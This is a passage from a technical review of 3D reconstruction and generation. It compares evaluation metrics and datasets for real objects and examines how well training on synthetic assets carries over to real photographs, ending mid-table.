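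On ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes with reference poses accurate to the millimetre, the order reverses. Under a 1-degree limit, the size of error in the worked example above, the classical method scored 45.6 and π³ scored 13.2. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) found similar results with newer networks, including VGGT-Ω. Feed-forward estimators were much faster but significantly less accurate, and scenes rebuilt from their poses usually looked worse, even when the classical software was limited to 256 features.

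The networks are improving quickly. Wang and colleagues report that VGGT-Ω raised the 3-degree score on ETH3D from VGGT's 18.8 to 56.3 with ten frames per scene. They trained it on 4 million labelled scenes and videos, then on 18 million unlabelled videos. In the second stage, one copy of the network learned to match the predictions of another on altered versions of the same frames. In a smaller test, the unlabelled videos lowered the error in 3D position only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.070. Many of the labels still came from structure from motion.

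For now, the sensible approach is probably to have a network make the first guess and then refine it with classical methods, as in the last row of the table. Pan and colleagues built a full system this way. It nearly matched π³ with bundle adjustment on CO3Dv2 and beat both π³ and the classical method on ETH3D. This approach should make many more object videos usable for reconstruction models, but it won't help with moving subjects such as dogs and dancers unless the network can also handle movement.

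### Complete shapes for real photographs

Better camera poses do little for latent flow models, which need the whole shape. The direct solution is to scan an object and then photograph it. Shrestha, Hu and colleagues (2022) did this for 998 tabletop objects in *A Real World Dataset for Multi-view 3D Reconstruction*. They scanned each object on a calibrated turntable, then placed it on a round chair and filmed it from all sides.

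The hard part was working out where the scanned shape sits in each frame. For most objects, Shrestha and colleagues rendered the scan from 150 known viewpoints, mixed these renderings with the real frames, and had COLMAP solve for all the cameras together. They then compared COLMAP's poses for the renderings with the true poses to find the seven unknown numbers that place the scan in the scene, including its real size. This method needs texture. For 108 objects, about one in nine, a person had to use the keyboard to line up the shape roughly, and a program then adjusted it until its outline matched the mask.

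Scanning and filming each object took about 20 minutes, and registering its shape to the video took about two hours, mostly without human help. At 20 minutes per object, one person would need over 80 working years to scan and film as many objects as TRELLIS-500K contains. Scanning real objects also doesn't guarantee a realistic mix of subjects. By the dataset's own categories, 538 of the 998 objects are toys, such as toy cars, toy animals and toy food, presumably because toys are rigid and small enough to fit on the turntable.

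Other datasets make similar compromises. NAVI (2023) aligns detailed scans to photographs in varied surroundings with nearly exact poses, but it has only 8,217 images. Large video collections such as uCO3D achieve their size by leaving out the scans. SAM 3D avoided scanning by having annotators match 3D shapes to ordinary photographs and position them by hand. Real3D learns from single photographs, without 3D shapes or additional views.

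## How is performance on real objects measured?

Few real photographs are paired with complete 3D shapes, which makes testing hard as well as training. An ideal test would give the model a photograph of a real kettle and compare the result with a 3D scan of the same kettle. Few test sets contain both, so most tests replace either the photograph or the scan with something easier to get.

### Comparing two shapes

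When the true shape is available, evaluators scatter points over both surfaces and measure how far apart they lie. Chamfer distance is the average distance from each point on one surface to the nearest point on the other, taken in both directions. With points $A$ on the model's output and points $B$ on the true shape,

$$\mathrm{CD}(A,B)=\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\min_{b\in B}\|a-b\|+\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\min_{a\in A}\|b-a\|\right)$$

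A lower Chamfer distance is better. Some papers add the distances in the two directions without halving the sum, and some square the distances, so Chamfer figures from different papers are rarely comparable. Figures within one paper may not be comparable either. On SA-3DAO, a test set described below, Chen and colleagues give SAM 3D a Chamfer distance of 0.040 in their main comparison and about 0.008 in a supplementary experiment. The F-scores are close (0.23 and 0.26), so the difference in Chamfer distance probably comes from the formula or the scale.

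The F-score counts how many points are close enough. Precision $P$ is the share of output points within a tolerance of the true surface, recall $R$ is the share of true points within the same tolerance of the output, and

$$F=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Chen and colleagues use a tolerance of 0.01 in a box that runs from −1 to 1, which is half a percent of the box's side. That is 1.5 millimetres for a kettle 30 centimetres tall and 5 centimetres for a ten-metre house.

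Both measures can disagree with people's judgement. Suppose a model builds the kettle perfectly but leaves out the handle, which holds 10% of the surface points at an average distance of 0.2 from the rest. The Chamfer distance is 0.01 and the F-score is 0.95. Suppose another model includes the handle, but its whole surface lies 0.015 from the true one, about 2 millimetres on the real kettle. Its Chamfer distance is 0.015 and its F-score is zero, so it does worse on both measures, though most people would prefer it.

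Voxel overlap, or intersection over union, is the number of grid cells that both shapes occupy divided by the number that either occupies. If each shape fills 1,000 cells and they share 600, the overlap is 600/1,400, or 0.43. Chen and colleagues fill a 64 × 64 × 64 grid from surface points, so each shape is a thin shell, and an error of one cell (5 millimetres on the kettle) can remove much of the overlap. They also report earth mover's distance, the smallest total movement needed to match the points of one shape one to one with the points of the other.

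Evaluators have to align the generated shape with the true one before measuring, because a single photograph doesn't determine an object's size. Chen and colleagues scale each mesh separately to fit the same box, then run iterative closest point, which repeatedly pairs nearby points and moves one shape to bring the pairs together. The benchmark in *3D-CoS* (2026) instead adjusts size, position and rotation about the vertical axis but not tilt, so a chair loses points for lying on its back but not for facing the wrong way.

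The resulting scores leave out errors in size, position and orientation, which matter a great deal when a robot reaches for the object. Chen and colleagues measure placement separately. On SA-3DAO, SAM 3D's average rotation error was about 21 degrees, compared with 33 to 40 degrees for pipelines that combine a shape generator with a separate pose estimator.

Separate scaling can also spread a local mistake over the whole object. If a fragment floating above the kettle makes the output 10% taller, scaling shrinks the kettle by 9%, and most of its points fall outside the half-percent tolerance. *Stanford-ORB* (Kuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) keeps only the largest connected piece of each output, which removes such fragments before scoring.

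### Comparing pictures

Evaluators can also render the output and compare it with a true picture from the same camera. PSNR, or peak signal-to-noise ratio, turns the average squared pixel error into decibels. For brightness values between 0 and 1,

$$\mathrm{PSNR}=-10\log_{10}(\mathrm{MSE})$$

A typical error of 10% of the brightness range gives a PSNR of 20 decibels, and 3% gives about 30. Blank backgrounds raise PSNR by lowering the average squared error. If the object covers a quarter of the picture and the rest is white in both versions, that error is a quarter of what it is on the object alone, and PSNR is 6 decibels higher. In *OmniObject3D*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) therefore counted only the pixels on the object when they compared renderings with video frames whose background they had removed.

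PSNR can also penalise a detail drawn slightly out of place more than a missing one. A sharp handle in the wrong position produces errors both where it is drawn and where it should be, while a missing handle produces errors only where it should be. LPIPS reduces this problem by comparing the features that a pretrained image network computes for the two pictures. These features change less when a handle moves by a few pixels.

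Both measures require the camera pose, which is known for renderings but not for ordinary photographs. *Cross-Platform Benchmark of Neural 3D Reconstruction for Autonomous Laboratory Robots* (2026) describes this problem for SAM 3D. Without the pose, PSNR partly measures the mismatch between the two viewpoints, and bits of background left around the object add further errors. An early inspection of the reconstructions also found mismatched details that could cause problems for a robot handling laboratory equipment.

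FID, or Fréchet inception distance, compares two collections of pictures instead of two individual ones. A network turns every picture into features, and the formula compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated set $g$ with those of the real set $r$:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_g-\mu_r\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_g+\Sigma_r-2(\Sigma_g\Sigma_r)^{1/2}\big)$$

With a single feature, FID reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. For example, means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 1 and 2 give $1+1=2$. *Large-Vocabulary 3D Diffusion Model with Transformer* (2023) used FID to evaluate objects generated after training on OmniObject3D, at 128 × 128 pixels, which is too coarse to show much fine texture. FID doesn't measure whether an output matches its input, so a model that turned every photographed shoe into a different but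 equally convincing shoe could score very well.

### Scores that need no true shape

ULIP and Uni3D are networks that place pictures and 3D point clouds in a common space of features. The score is the similarity between the features $f$ of the input picture and the features $g$ of the generated shape, usually the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{sim}(f,g)=\frac{f\cdot g}{\|f\|\,\|g\|}$$

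Chen and colleagues compute the ULIP score from 8,192 points on each generated surface. It works for any picture because it doesn't require knowing the real shape. A high score means that the output is roughly the kind of thing the picture shows, but its proportions may still be wrong. Chen and colleagues warn that a finer mesh raises the score. TripoSG, which has the highest score in their comparison, uses a much finer mesh than the other models.

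### Asking people

In a preference test, people see two outputs for the same input and choose the better one. An Elo rating, a system best known from chess, puts the results of many such choices on one scale. If model A's rating is $\Delta$ points above model B's, the expected odds that a person prefers A are

$$10^{\Delta/400}:1$$

A 400-point gap means odds of 10:1. Annotators preferred SAM 3D to earlier models by about 5:1 on real photographs, which corresponds to a gap of $400\log_{10}5\approx 280$ points.

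The largest public test of this kind is 3D Arena, a website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous outputs. *3D Arena* (Ebert, 2025) analysed 123,243 votes from 8,096 people on 19 models. The site gives voters almost no guidance on what to look for, and presentation affected the votes. TRELLIS can produce Gaussian splats or a mesh, and its splats scored 78 points higher than its meshes, enough to win about 61% of direct comparisons. The viewer shows splats in bright, unlit colours and meshes under simulated lights. Models with surface colour scored 144 points higher on average than models without it, though the two groups also differed in other ways.

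Votes are also a poor measure of practical usefulness. The rating of one model, InstantMesh, fell from 1278 to 1016 when a second program rebuilt its meshes with the fewer, tidier polygons that animators tend to want.

Chen and colleagues asked annotators the narrower question of which output most accurately matched the object in the photograph. Annotators then compared the winner with the next model's output, with the models in random order and their names hidden. In related work on SAM 3D's training data, two annotators made the same choice less than 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they had chosen at random. If all pairs were equally hard and each person independently had the same chance of picking the better output, 75% agreement would mean that each was right about 85% of the time. Chen and colleagues attributed most of the disagreement to pairs that were nearly identical or had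 no clear winner.

A shared taste among raters can produce a 5:1 result, but random disagreement alone can't, because it pulls win rates towards 50%. SAM 3D learned partly from annotators' choices between candidate shapes, so some of its lead may come from learning what people like in this kind of comparison.

### The test sets

Six collections appear most often below. They differ in what the model receives and in where the "true" shape comes from.

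| Test set | Objects | Input picture | True shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scanned Objects | 1,030 | rendering of a scan | scan |
| Toys4K | 4,179 | rendering of a digital model | the digital model |
| OmniObject3D | 6,000 | rendering of a scan, or video frame | scan |
| Stanford-ORB | 14 | photograph | scan |
| ISO3D | 101 | AI-generated picture | none |
| SA-3DAO | 1,000 | photograph | artist's reconstruction |

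Google's robotics researchers built the Google Scanned Objects dataset with a custom scanner that stands objects on glass, so the scans include the underside. In *Google Scanned Objects*, Downs, Francis and colleagues (2022) sort the 1,030 objects into 17 categories. Five of these are toys, with 194 objects (19%) in total: action figures (17), board games (17), block toys (10), stuffed toys (3) and other toys (147). There are more shoes (254) than toys, but another 216 objects have no category, so the number of toys may be higher.

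No object in the set is larger than about 50 centimetres, and the scanner can't properly capture shiny or transparent surfaces. A high score is therefore no evidence that a generator works on sofas or wine glasses, and only weak evidence that it works on steel kettles.

Tests on Google Scanned Objects usually use renders of the scans on a blank background, although papers often call this a real-world test. The shapes and surface colours are real, but the lighting and capture conditions are those of a renderer. The test can show whether a model handles the shape of a real shoe, but not whether it handles a shoe in a dark hallway with a bag in front of it.

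Many evaluations also use only a small part of the set. *ASV3D* (2026), a method for single-view reconstruction, was tested on just 30 objects from the set. Among the methods compared, FreeSplatter had a slightly better Chamfer distance than Era3D (0.0168 against 0.0171), but Era3D had better overlap (0.546 against 0.518). With only 30 objects, the small difference in Chamfer distance could easily be due to chance. The paper also includes real handheld photographs, but it has no 3D shapes for them, so the results can only be judged by eye.

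Toys4K can show whether a model copes with new artist-made assets, but not with real objects, because none of its 4,179 digital models is a scan. Stojanov, Thai and Rehg (2021) collected them from Sketchfab and three similar websites for *Using Shape to Categorize*, a study of how computers learn object categories from few examples. They chose 105 categories that young children meet, with advice from developmental psychologists. The largest are chairs (210), bottles (111), robots (105) and dogs (103). The dataset's name is misleading, since no category is called "toy" and the only clear playthings by name are balls (44) and chess pieces (49), about 2% of the total. Many other models may look like toys, but the list doesn't record style.

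OmniObject3D is much broader than Google's set, with 190 everyday categories that include fruit, bread and furniture. Wu and colleagues scanned each object and also filmed it with an iPhone, so the dataset has both renderings and real footage of the same object. For two of the objects, they fitted one 3D representation to the renderings and another to the video frames. PSNR was highest for the renderings and lower for the real frames, even with the background removed.

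The OmniObject3D paper tested ten programs that recognise objects from 3D points, all trained on ModelNet, a collection of digital models. The programs were right 91% to 94% of the time on new ModelNet objects but only 39% to 50% of the time on clean OmniObject3D scans. The best program on ModelNet was not the best on the scans. Recognition is a different task from generation, but these results suggest that testing on the same kind of data as the training set can overstate performance on real objects.

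Stanford-ORB comes closest to the ideal test. Kuang and colleagues scanned 14 objects, including a teapot, a pitcher and a gnome, and photographed each in three everyday indoor or outdoor settings. They recorded the light with a chrome ball, so evaluators can also check how well a method predicts an object's appearance in another setting. They argue that synthetic tests favour methods that share the rendering software's assumptions, such as a perfect camera with no noise. Capturing one object took about three hours and processing it another ten, which helps explain why there are only 14. The objects stand alone on a small platform, so the test doesn't include clutter.

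3D Arena uses a picture set called ISO3D. Ebert made it by generating pictures of single objects on white backgrounds from text prompts with an image model, then keeping the 100 clearest (Chen and colleagues count 101). The objects don't exist, so a generator's output can't be compared with a true shape, and some of the pictures are physically impossible. The set suits people who turn AI-generated pictures into 3D assets, but it provides little evidence of how well generators work on photographs.

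SA-3DAO, which Meta released with SAM 3D, covers the widest range of subjects. Professional artists made its 1,000 untextured meshes from natural photographs of churches, ski lifts, escalators, animals, face masks, clothing and other subjects. Simple objects took up to five minutes to model, and hard ones took more than five hours. The artists matched the visible pixels and inferred the hidden parts from symmetry, context and common sense.

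When an artist models a solid object from a photograph, about half the surface faces away from the camera, so roughly half of the reference shape is an informed guess. A generator that gives a house a plausible back door can lose points because the artist imagined a blank wall. Having two artists model the same photograph and scoring one shape against the other would show how high a score a generator could reasonably be expected to reach.

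### Test objects in the training data

A test overstates performance when the model has already trained on its objects. Toys4K carries this risk because some of its models come from Sketchfab, the source of all of Objaverse. Google Scanned Objects does too, since it is free to download and most of the early projects that Downs and colleagues list used it for training. The overstatement is probably small for large models, because Pu and colleagues found little copying in TRELLIS, but it could still matter when two models differ by a percent or two.

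The main SAM 3D paper lists SA-3DAO among the fine-tuning data, but the supplement instead lists Art-3DO, a separate set of artist-made meshes. This looks like a naming error. Even if the two sets don't overlap, artists made both by a similar process, so SAM 3D has been trained on how artists fill in the unseen back of an object, and its competitors probably have not.

### The same models on two test sets

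Chen and colleagues ran SAM 3D and six other image-to-3D models on both SA-3DAO and ISO3D. Higher is better in every column except Chamfer distance, where lower is better.

| Model | SA-3DAO: F-score | SA-3DAO: Chamfer | ISO3D: ULIP | ISO3D: Uni3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRELLIS | 0.148 | 0.090 | 0.147 | 0.370 |
| Hunyuan3D-2.1 | 0.140 | 0.113 | 0.129 | 0.355 |
| Hunyuan3D-2.0 | 0.157 | 0.087 | 0.148 | 0.366 |
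| Direct3D-S2 | 0.151 | 0.096 | 0.141 | 0.365 |
| TripoSG | 0.153 | 0.084 | 0.153 | 0.369 |
| Hi3DGen | 0.163 | 0.094 | 0.142 | 0.359 |
| SAM 3D | 0.234 | 0.040 | 0.149 | 0.371 |

Two models can score about the same on one benchmark and very differently on another. TRELLIS and SAM 3D are practically tied on ISO3D, with ULIP scores of 0.147 and 0.149, but on SA-3DAO, SAM 3D's F-score is almost 60% higher and its Chamfer distance is less than half as large.

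Even within SA-3DAO, the ranking of the other six models depends on the measure. Hi3DGen has the best F-score of the six but only the fourth-best Chamfer distance. SAM 3D's lead is large enough that it ranks first whichever measure is used, but its F-score of 0.234 means that only about a quarter of the points fall within the half-percent tolerance.

The difference between the ISO3D and SA-3DAO results doesn't isolate the effect of real photographs, because the two test sets also use different measures. On ISO3D, the ULIP scores of all seven models lie between 0.129 and 0.153. A score that only measures how well a shape resembles the picture might have shown little difference between the models on SA-3DAO too. The SA-3DAO photographs also contain small and partly hidden objects, unlike the clean ISO3D pictures.

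A fairer comparison uses the same measure on both kinds of picture. Chen and colleagues put textures from several models on SAM 3D's shapes and asked annotators which they preferred. Against Hunyuan3D-2.0, SAM 3D's texture won 70% of the time on ISO3D, 77% to 78% on two sets based on photographs, and 86% on crowded scenes from LVIS. Against UniTEX, a model that only makes textures, it won 83% of the time on ISO3D and 84% to 88% on the three photographic sets. (The results against TRELLIS and Hunyuan3D-2.1 are omitted because they are identical on all three photographic sets, which may be a copying error.) SAM 3D's win rate was therefore 1 to 16 percentage points higher on real photographs than on ISO3D. However, the test covers only texture, and it doesn't separate the effect of a real camera from the effect of clutter.

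## How well does synthetic-only training carry over to real rigid objects?

Rigid objects such as kettles, shoes and cars are the easiest real things for a 3D generator because they keep their shape. Synthetic-only training carries over to them well when the model receives several pictures with known camera poses. It carries over noticeably less well from a single photograph, mainly because one photograph leaves more of the object unseen.

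### More assets gave better new views

In 2023 the main argument for synthetic data was that more of it kept helping. Deitke and colleagues trained Zero123, which draws new views of an object from a single picture, on 800, 8,000, 80,000, 800,000 and 10 million assets, and tested each version on Google Scanned Objects. The new views, measured by LPIPS, kept improving as the training set grew. PixelNeRF, which builds a 3D scene from one or a few posed pictures, showed the same trend up to 2 million assets, though they tested it on held-back assets from the training collection.

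The Objaverse-XL paper also includes a test on real photographs. A PixelNeRF pretrained on Objaverse-XL was trained further on DTU, a small set of objects photographed in a laboratory. It scored 17.5 decibels on new views from a single picture, against 15.3 for a PixelNeRF trained on DTU alone. That is about 40% less squared error, so pretraining on rendered assets did help with real objects.

The Zero123 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Deitke and colleagues started from the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on a huge number of internet pictures, so the model had already learned a lot about how real things look. The test pictures were renderings of scans. Each step also took about ten times as many assets as the one before, and datasets can't keep growing at that rate for long.

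### Training on random shapes

*LRM-Zero* is a more radical test of synthetic data, because its training set contains no recognisable objects at all. A program builds each training object as follows:

1. It picks between one and nine basic shapes from cubes, spheres, cylinders, cones and tori (doughnut shapes). Low numbers are likelier, and the average is about four.
2. It stretches each shape by a random amount along each axis, turns it at random and puts it somewhere in the standard box. The pieces may overlap or float apart.
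3. It covers every surface with a randomly chosen texture.
4. It makes about half of the surfaces bumpy.
5. In 40% of the objects it cuts a piece out with another basic shape, which leaves a hollow. In another 20% it adds a wire frame, which gives thin bars.

The team rendered 32 views of each of 400,000 of these objects, roughly the number of usable assets in Objaverse. They trained GS-LRM on the renderings and compared it with the same model trained on Objaverse. GS-LRM is a large reconstruction model that turns several images with known camera poses into Gaussian splats. The test sets were Google Scanned Objects and ABO, a collection of Amazon product models, and all the input images were renderings. The table gives PSNR in decibels at 512 × 512 pixels.

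| Test set | Input views | Trained on Objaverse | Trained on random shapes | Extra squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Scanned Objects | 8 | 33.2 | 31.6 | about 45% |
| Google Scanned Objects | 4 | 30.5 | 28.5 | about 60% |
| ABO | 8 | 30.9 | 28.7 | about 65% |
| ABO | 4 | 29.1 | 25.4 | about 135% |

With eight views of a scanned object, the typical pixel error is 2.6% of the brightness range for the random-shape model and 2.2% for the other model. The team saw no significant visual difference between the two in most cases, even though the random-shape model was never trained on shoes or cups. With four views of the Amazon products, the gap is much larger, and the random-shape model has more than twice the squared error.

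The training shapes seem to need the right local features. Removing both the cut-out pieces and the wire frames lowered the score on Google Scanned Objects by 0.9 decibels (at a lower resolution), and the cut-outs accounted for nearly all of the drop. Models trained without cut-outs made structural mistakes on hollow objects. Wire frames hardly changed the score, but models trained without them failed on chair legs, table legs and rails. Bumpy surfaces raised the score by another decibel. Too much variety also caused problems, since training usually broke down when 60% or more of the objects had a piece cut out.

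More random shapes didn't help much. The team made 8 million, twenty times as many as in the main experiment, but after they adjusted the length of training, the best score was 31.5 decibels with either number. They suspect that the model was too small to benefit. Another possible reason is that shapes made by one recipe soon stop adding variety, whereas Objaverse has many contributors with different ideas. Doubling the length of training improved both models, but it improved the Objaverse one more, widening its lead on Google Scanned Objects from 1.1 to 1.7 decibels.

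Each model is also better on its own kind of data. On held-back random shapes, the Objaverse-trained model scored 26.5 decibels and LRM-Zero 28.2.

LRM-Zero does badly on parts of an object that no input picture shows, and even eight views can miss some parts. The Objaverse-trained model fills them in better, which the paper gives as the likely main reason for the gap in scores. The paper also says that random shapes are hard to use for training a model that works from one picture. LRM-Zero can still work from a sentence or one picture if another model first generates the views it needs. The paper shows this with Instant3D for text and a similar generator for images.

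### Real cars

Cars outdoors are a hard test for a model trained on renderings because their paint and windows reflect their surroundings. In *Infer3D*, Kiruga, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested several models on RealCars, a set of real cars captured in everyday settings. One of the models, Splatter Image, was trained only on synthetic cars and converts a picture into Gaussian splats in a single pass.

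Their own method, Infer3D, uses the same network but doesn't feed it the photograph. An image generator $G$, also trained only on synthetic cars, turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture of a car. Splatter Image, written $\Phi$, turns that picture into a 3D shape, and a renderer $R$ draws the shape from a camera $\theta$. The method then looks for the car and the camera that together best reproduce the photograph $I$:

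$$\hat z,\hat\theta=\arg\min_{z,\theta}\;\mathcal{L}\big(R(\Phi(G(z)),\theta),\,I\big)+\lambda\,\|z-\bar z\|^2$$

The last term keeps $z$ close to the average starting value $\bar z$, so the generator still draws plausible cars. Splatter Image therefore always receives the kind of picture it trained on. The search starts with 600 guesses (30 orientations times 20 cars), adjusts them step by step and drops the worst until five remain.

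Kiruga and colleagues compared features from DINOv2, an image encoder, together with the estimated depth at each pixel. Comparing the pixels themselves would fail, because a reflection of a tree on a real bonnet has no counterpart in the synthetic cars. Kiruga and colleagues report Chamfer distance in square metres, so it averages squared distances.

| Method | How it works | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
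| Infer3D | search, synthetic cars | 0.131 | 0.093 |
| Splatter Image with DINOv2 features and depth | single pass, synthetic cars | 0.152 | 0.134 |
| Splatter Image | single pass, synthetic cars | 0.219 | 0.179 |
| SF3D | image to mesh, not specific to cars | 0.242 | 0.206 |
| 3D GAN Inversion | search, synthetic cars | 0.387 | 0.373 |
| LGM | trained on Objaverse | 0.405 | 0.307 |
| BRFI | search, synthetic cars | 0.491 | 0.502 |

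Infer3D's mean error is 40% lower than Splatter Image's, so much of Splatter Image's error was avoidable with the same synthetic cars. But much of the improvement came from Infer3D's extra inputs. When Kiruga and colleagues fine-tuned Splatter Image with the same DINOv2 features and estimated depth (second row), its mean error fell from 0.219 to 0.152, which is about three quarters of the gap to Infer3D's 0.131 (about half for the median). Infer3D's result is not quite synthetic-only, because DINOv2 learned its features from ordinary photographs.

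None of the methods is accurate in absolute terms. A squared distance of 0.131 square metres corresponds to a typical error of 26 to 36 centimetres, depending on whether the figure adds or averages the two directions. The two older search methods did worse than the plain single pass, so searching doesn't guarantee better accuracy. LGM's poor result doesn't show that a broad training set is harmful, since a model trained only on cars can hardly mistake a car for something else.

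In the same work, Splatter Image also failed after training on real footage, which suggests that synthetic data is not the only cause. Its version for CO3D's fire hydrants scored 21.5 decibels from the usual viewpoints and 15.7 from random camera positions and angles. Infer3D, whose generator had also learned from real hydrants, dropped from 20.6 to 18.5, but it was also given the true depth of the scene. In a separate test without depth, it scored 17.5 instead of 18.5. People film hydrants from standing height, so the footage contains no views from below or at a steep tilt. A renderer can put the camera anywhere, so synthetic data could easily cover this kind of shift.

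Searching takes about 2.8 minutes per object, so Kiruga and colleagues first measure how well their generator reproduces the input and search only when it does badly. In a stream of hydrant pictures with 10% from unusual viewpoints, this averaged 19 seconds per picture and scored 21.2 decibels, slightly better than Splatter Image alone (20.9) or searching every time (20.3).

### Occlusion and reflections

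*RecGen3D* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports good results on real photographs but attributes some failures to synthetic data. A version of the pose-estimating network VGGT first turns a few pictures without camera poses into a point cloud in the object's standard orientation, and a diffusion model then generates a complete mesh around it. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both parts on renderings of 40,000 assets from Objaverse-XL.

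Huang and colleagues tested RecGen3D on real footage, using four frames from each of 40 CO3D videos across 20 categories. It reached an F-score of 0.84 and a Chamfer distance of 0.029, compared with 0.80 and 0.037 for ReconViaGen, a similar system trained on 390,000 assets. The reference shapes were structure-from-motion point clouds, so the test mostly measures accuracy on the parts visible in the videos. They also show plausible meshes from casual photographs of objects such as a nail clipper and a bunch of flowers.

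They say the synthetic training data ultimately limits the method's robustness, and that heavy occlusion and reflective materials under uncontrolled light still produce worse shapes. In one failure, two figures partly hide each other and a face loses fine detail. Thin or perforated objects also come out simplified or broken, but they attribute this to the generator's tendency to produce smooth surfaces.

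The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by training the same system on real captures, and there are other possible causes. They rendered each training object alone, so the pictures contain no occlusion, which a team could add without photographs by rendering objects in front of one another. They also removed transparent objects from the training set. Hong and colleagues trained LRM partly on real videos and still list shiny metal and glossy ceramics among its weaknesses. LRM gives every point the same colour from all directions, so it can't reproduce a highlight on a kettle that moves as the viewer moves, however much data it is trained on.

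RecGen3D's success on photographs also did not come from renderings alone, because VGGT had learned from a very large and varied collection before Huang and colleagues adapted it on renderings. The adaptation did help with objects, cutting VGGT's average rotation error on rendered Google scans from 8.2 to 2.2 degrees.

### Matching visible detail and supplying unseen shape

The good results of LRM-Zero and the failures on cars are compatible once the task is split in two. Call the part of the surface that the pictures show $v$ and the hidden part $h$. For pictures $I$, the probability of a whole shape is

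$$p(v,h\mid I)=p(v\mid I)\;p(h\mid v,I)$$

The first factor concerns visible detail. If two posed pictures show the same scratch, triangulation gives its position, whether the scratch is on a kettle, a skull or a random pile of cones. A model can therefore learn to match and triangulate patches by training on any objects with enough texture and variety of shape. With several good views, the pictures determine $v$ almost completely, so the training set matters little.

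The second factor concerns the unseen side. If no picture shows the back of the kettle, geometry says very little about it, and the model has to rely on regularities from training: kettles are usually symmetrical, they have flat bottoms, and the handle continues behind the body. Objaverse contains such regularities and random shapes don't. A model that gives a single answer and minimises squared error will return roughly

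$$\hat h=\mathbb{E}_p[\,h\mid v,I\,]$$

which is the average of all the hidden sides that fit the visible part, weighted by how common they were in training. Hong and colleagues suspect that this averaging is why LRM produces blurry textures on hidden parts.

A single picture also leaves the depth of every visible point uncertain, because there is no second line of sight. The model has to infer depth from shading, perspective and what it has learned about similar objects, which makes single photographs much harder. LRM scored 19.6 decibels from single pictures of 100 Google scans, while LRM-Zero scored 28.5 from four posed pictures on the same collection. The models and test views differ, so the nine-decibel gap is only a rough guide to how much the extra pictures help.

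Several of the results above fit this account. When the number of views fell from eight to four, LRM-Zero's quality dropped more than the Objaverse-trained model's on both test sets. Neither arrangement had a camera looking up from below, so the model always had to infer the underside. RecGen3D reached an F-score of 0.66 on Google Scanned Objects with two views, 0.74 with four and 0.77 with eight. The first two extra views helped more than the next four, presumably because they showed more new surface.

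The best direct evidence comes from Infer3D's tests on hydrants. From familiar viewpoints, Splatter Image beat Infer3D by 5.7 decibels on views close to the input picture but by only 0.9 on the views most hidden from it. Splatter Image can copy visible detail from its input, which Infer3D can't do because the photograph never reaches its 3D network. Most of Splatter Image's lead disappears on the hidden views, where it has no such detail to copy.

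Knowledge about an object's hidden parts can also come from ordinary images instead of 3D assets. Kiruga and colleagues tested this on 25 partly hidden objects, including mugs, teapots and helmets. They combined a version of Splatter Image trained on Objaverse with an image generator trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Searching with this generator reduced the Chamfer distance from 0.206 to 0.145 (30%) compared with using the 3D network directly, and restored missing handles. The gain was smallest for helmets, at 7%.

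The split also shows that the two problems Huang and colleagues describe, occlusion and reflection, are different. An object in front of a kettle hides part of its surface, so the model needs more views or more knowledge of kettles. A reflection disrupts the matching between views, as it does in structure from motion. More views don't fix that unless the model has learned to ignore highlights, and evenly lit training renderings give it few chances to learn this.

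### Synthetic, real and mixed data in the original LRM

Hong and colleagues made the most direct comparison for single-picture input in 2023. They trained a smaller version of LRM three times: on renderings of Objaverse assets only, on real videos from MVImgNet only, and on both. They tested each model on 50 new Objaverse shapes and 50 new MVImgNet videos, giving it one picture at a time and comparing its output with 15 reference views of the object. LPIPS scores are multiplied by 100, and lower is better.

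| Training data | PSNR | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic only | 15.5 | 29.3 |
| Real only | 17.5 | 22.0 |
| Both | 19.0 | 19.1 |

Synthetic-only training did worst, although Objaverse supplied about three times as many objects as MVImgNet. Adding MVImgNet's real videos to the synthetic data cut the squared error by more than half, and adding the synthetic assets to the real videos cut it by about 30%. The two sources probably complement each other, since rendered assets show the whole object, while MVImgNet's videos show real surfaces and light but only part of the way around each object.

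The figures are hard to interpret because they average two halves of the test, and each half resembled the training data of a different model. The half that favoured the real-only model came from the same source as its training videos, with the same kind of camera path and background-removal software. The other half favoured the synthetic-only model. A third collection that neither model had trained on would have been a fairer test. The reference views in the video half also lie fairly close to the input, so scores there depend more on copying visible detail than on guessing the back of the object.

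Hong and colleagues suggest that the real videos helped because they vary more in lighting, object size and camera position, so part of the gap may have little to do with realism. Another of their experiments gives some support to the role of camera position. When they stopped converting the input cameras to a standard position, the score of the model trained on both sources fell from 19.0 to 15.3 decibels, about the same drop as when they trained it without real data. They propose rendering the synthetic assets with more variation, which would test this explanation directly.

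Most later work suggests that synthetic assets alone are not enough for single photographs. *Real3D* adds ordinary single photographs to the training, on the premise that synthetic assets don't represent the shapes of real objects and are hard to collect in larger numbers. The uCO3D comparison of filmed and synthetic training objects also supports this, as do Kiruga and colleagues' results on cars, where features learned from photographs reduced the error of a model trained on synthetic cars. The apparent exception, *LRM-Zero*, used at least four posed pictures of every object, and it also describes its data as a poor fit for single-view training.

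## What does training on real captures and photographs add?

Developers have added real data to 3D training in two main ways. Some use videos of objects, with camera poses estimated by software, while Meta's SAM 3D team started from single photographs and had people match a 3D shape to each object. So far, training on videos has mostly made results look more realistic and has done little to improve their shape. SAM 3D improved a great deal on both shape and colour, but much of that improvement came before it trained on any photographs of real objects.

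### Training on filmed objects

uCO3D, the collection of about 170,000 filmed objects, gives the clearest comparison for text-to-3D generation. Liu and colleagues built two generators on the Instant3D plan of four drawn views followed by reconstruction. They trained one on renderings of uCO3D's Gaussian splats and the other on renderings of artist-made assets similar to Objaverse. Each generator had a reconstruction model trained on the same kind of data, so the comparison covers the whole pipeline.

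They tested both on 100 captions of uCO3D objects held back from training and on 100 captions from the synthetic collection, which they call "surreal". They scored the results by FID against pictures of the actual objects (lower is better).

| Training data | Captions of real objects | Captions of synthetic objects |
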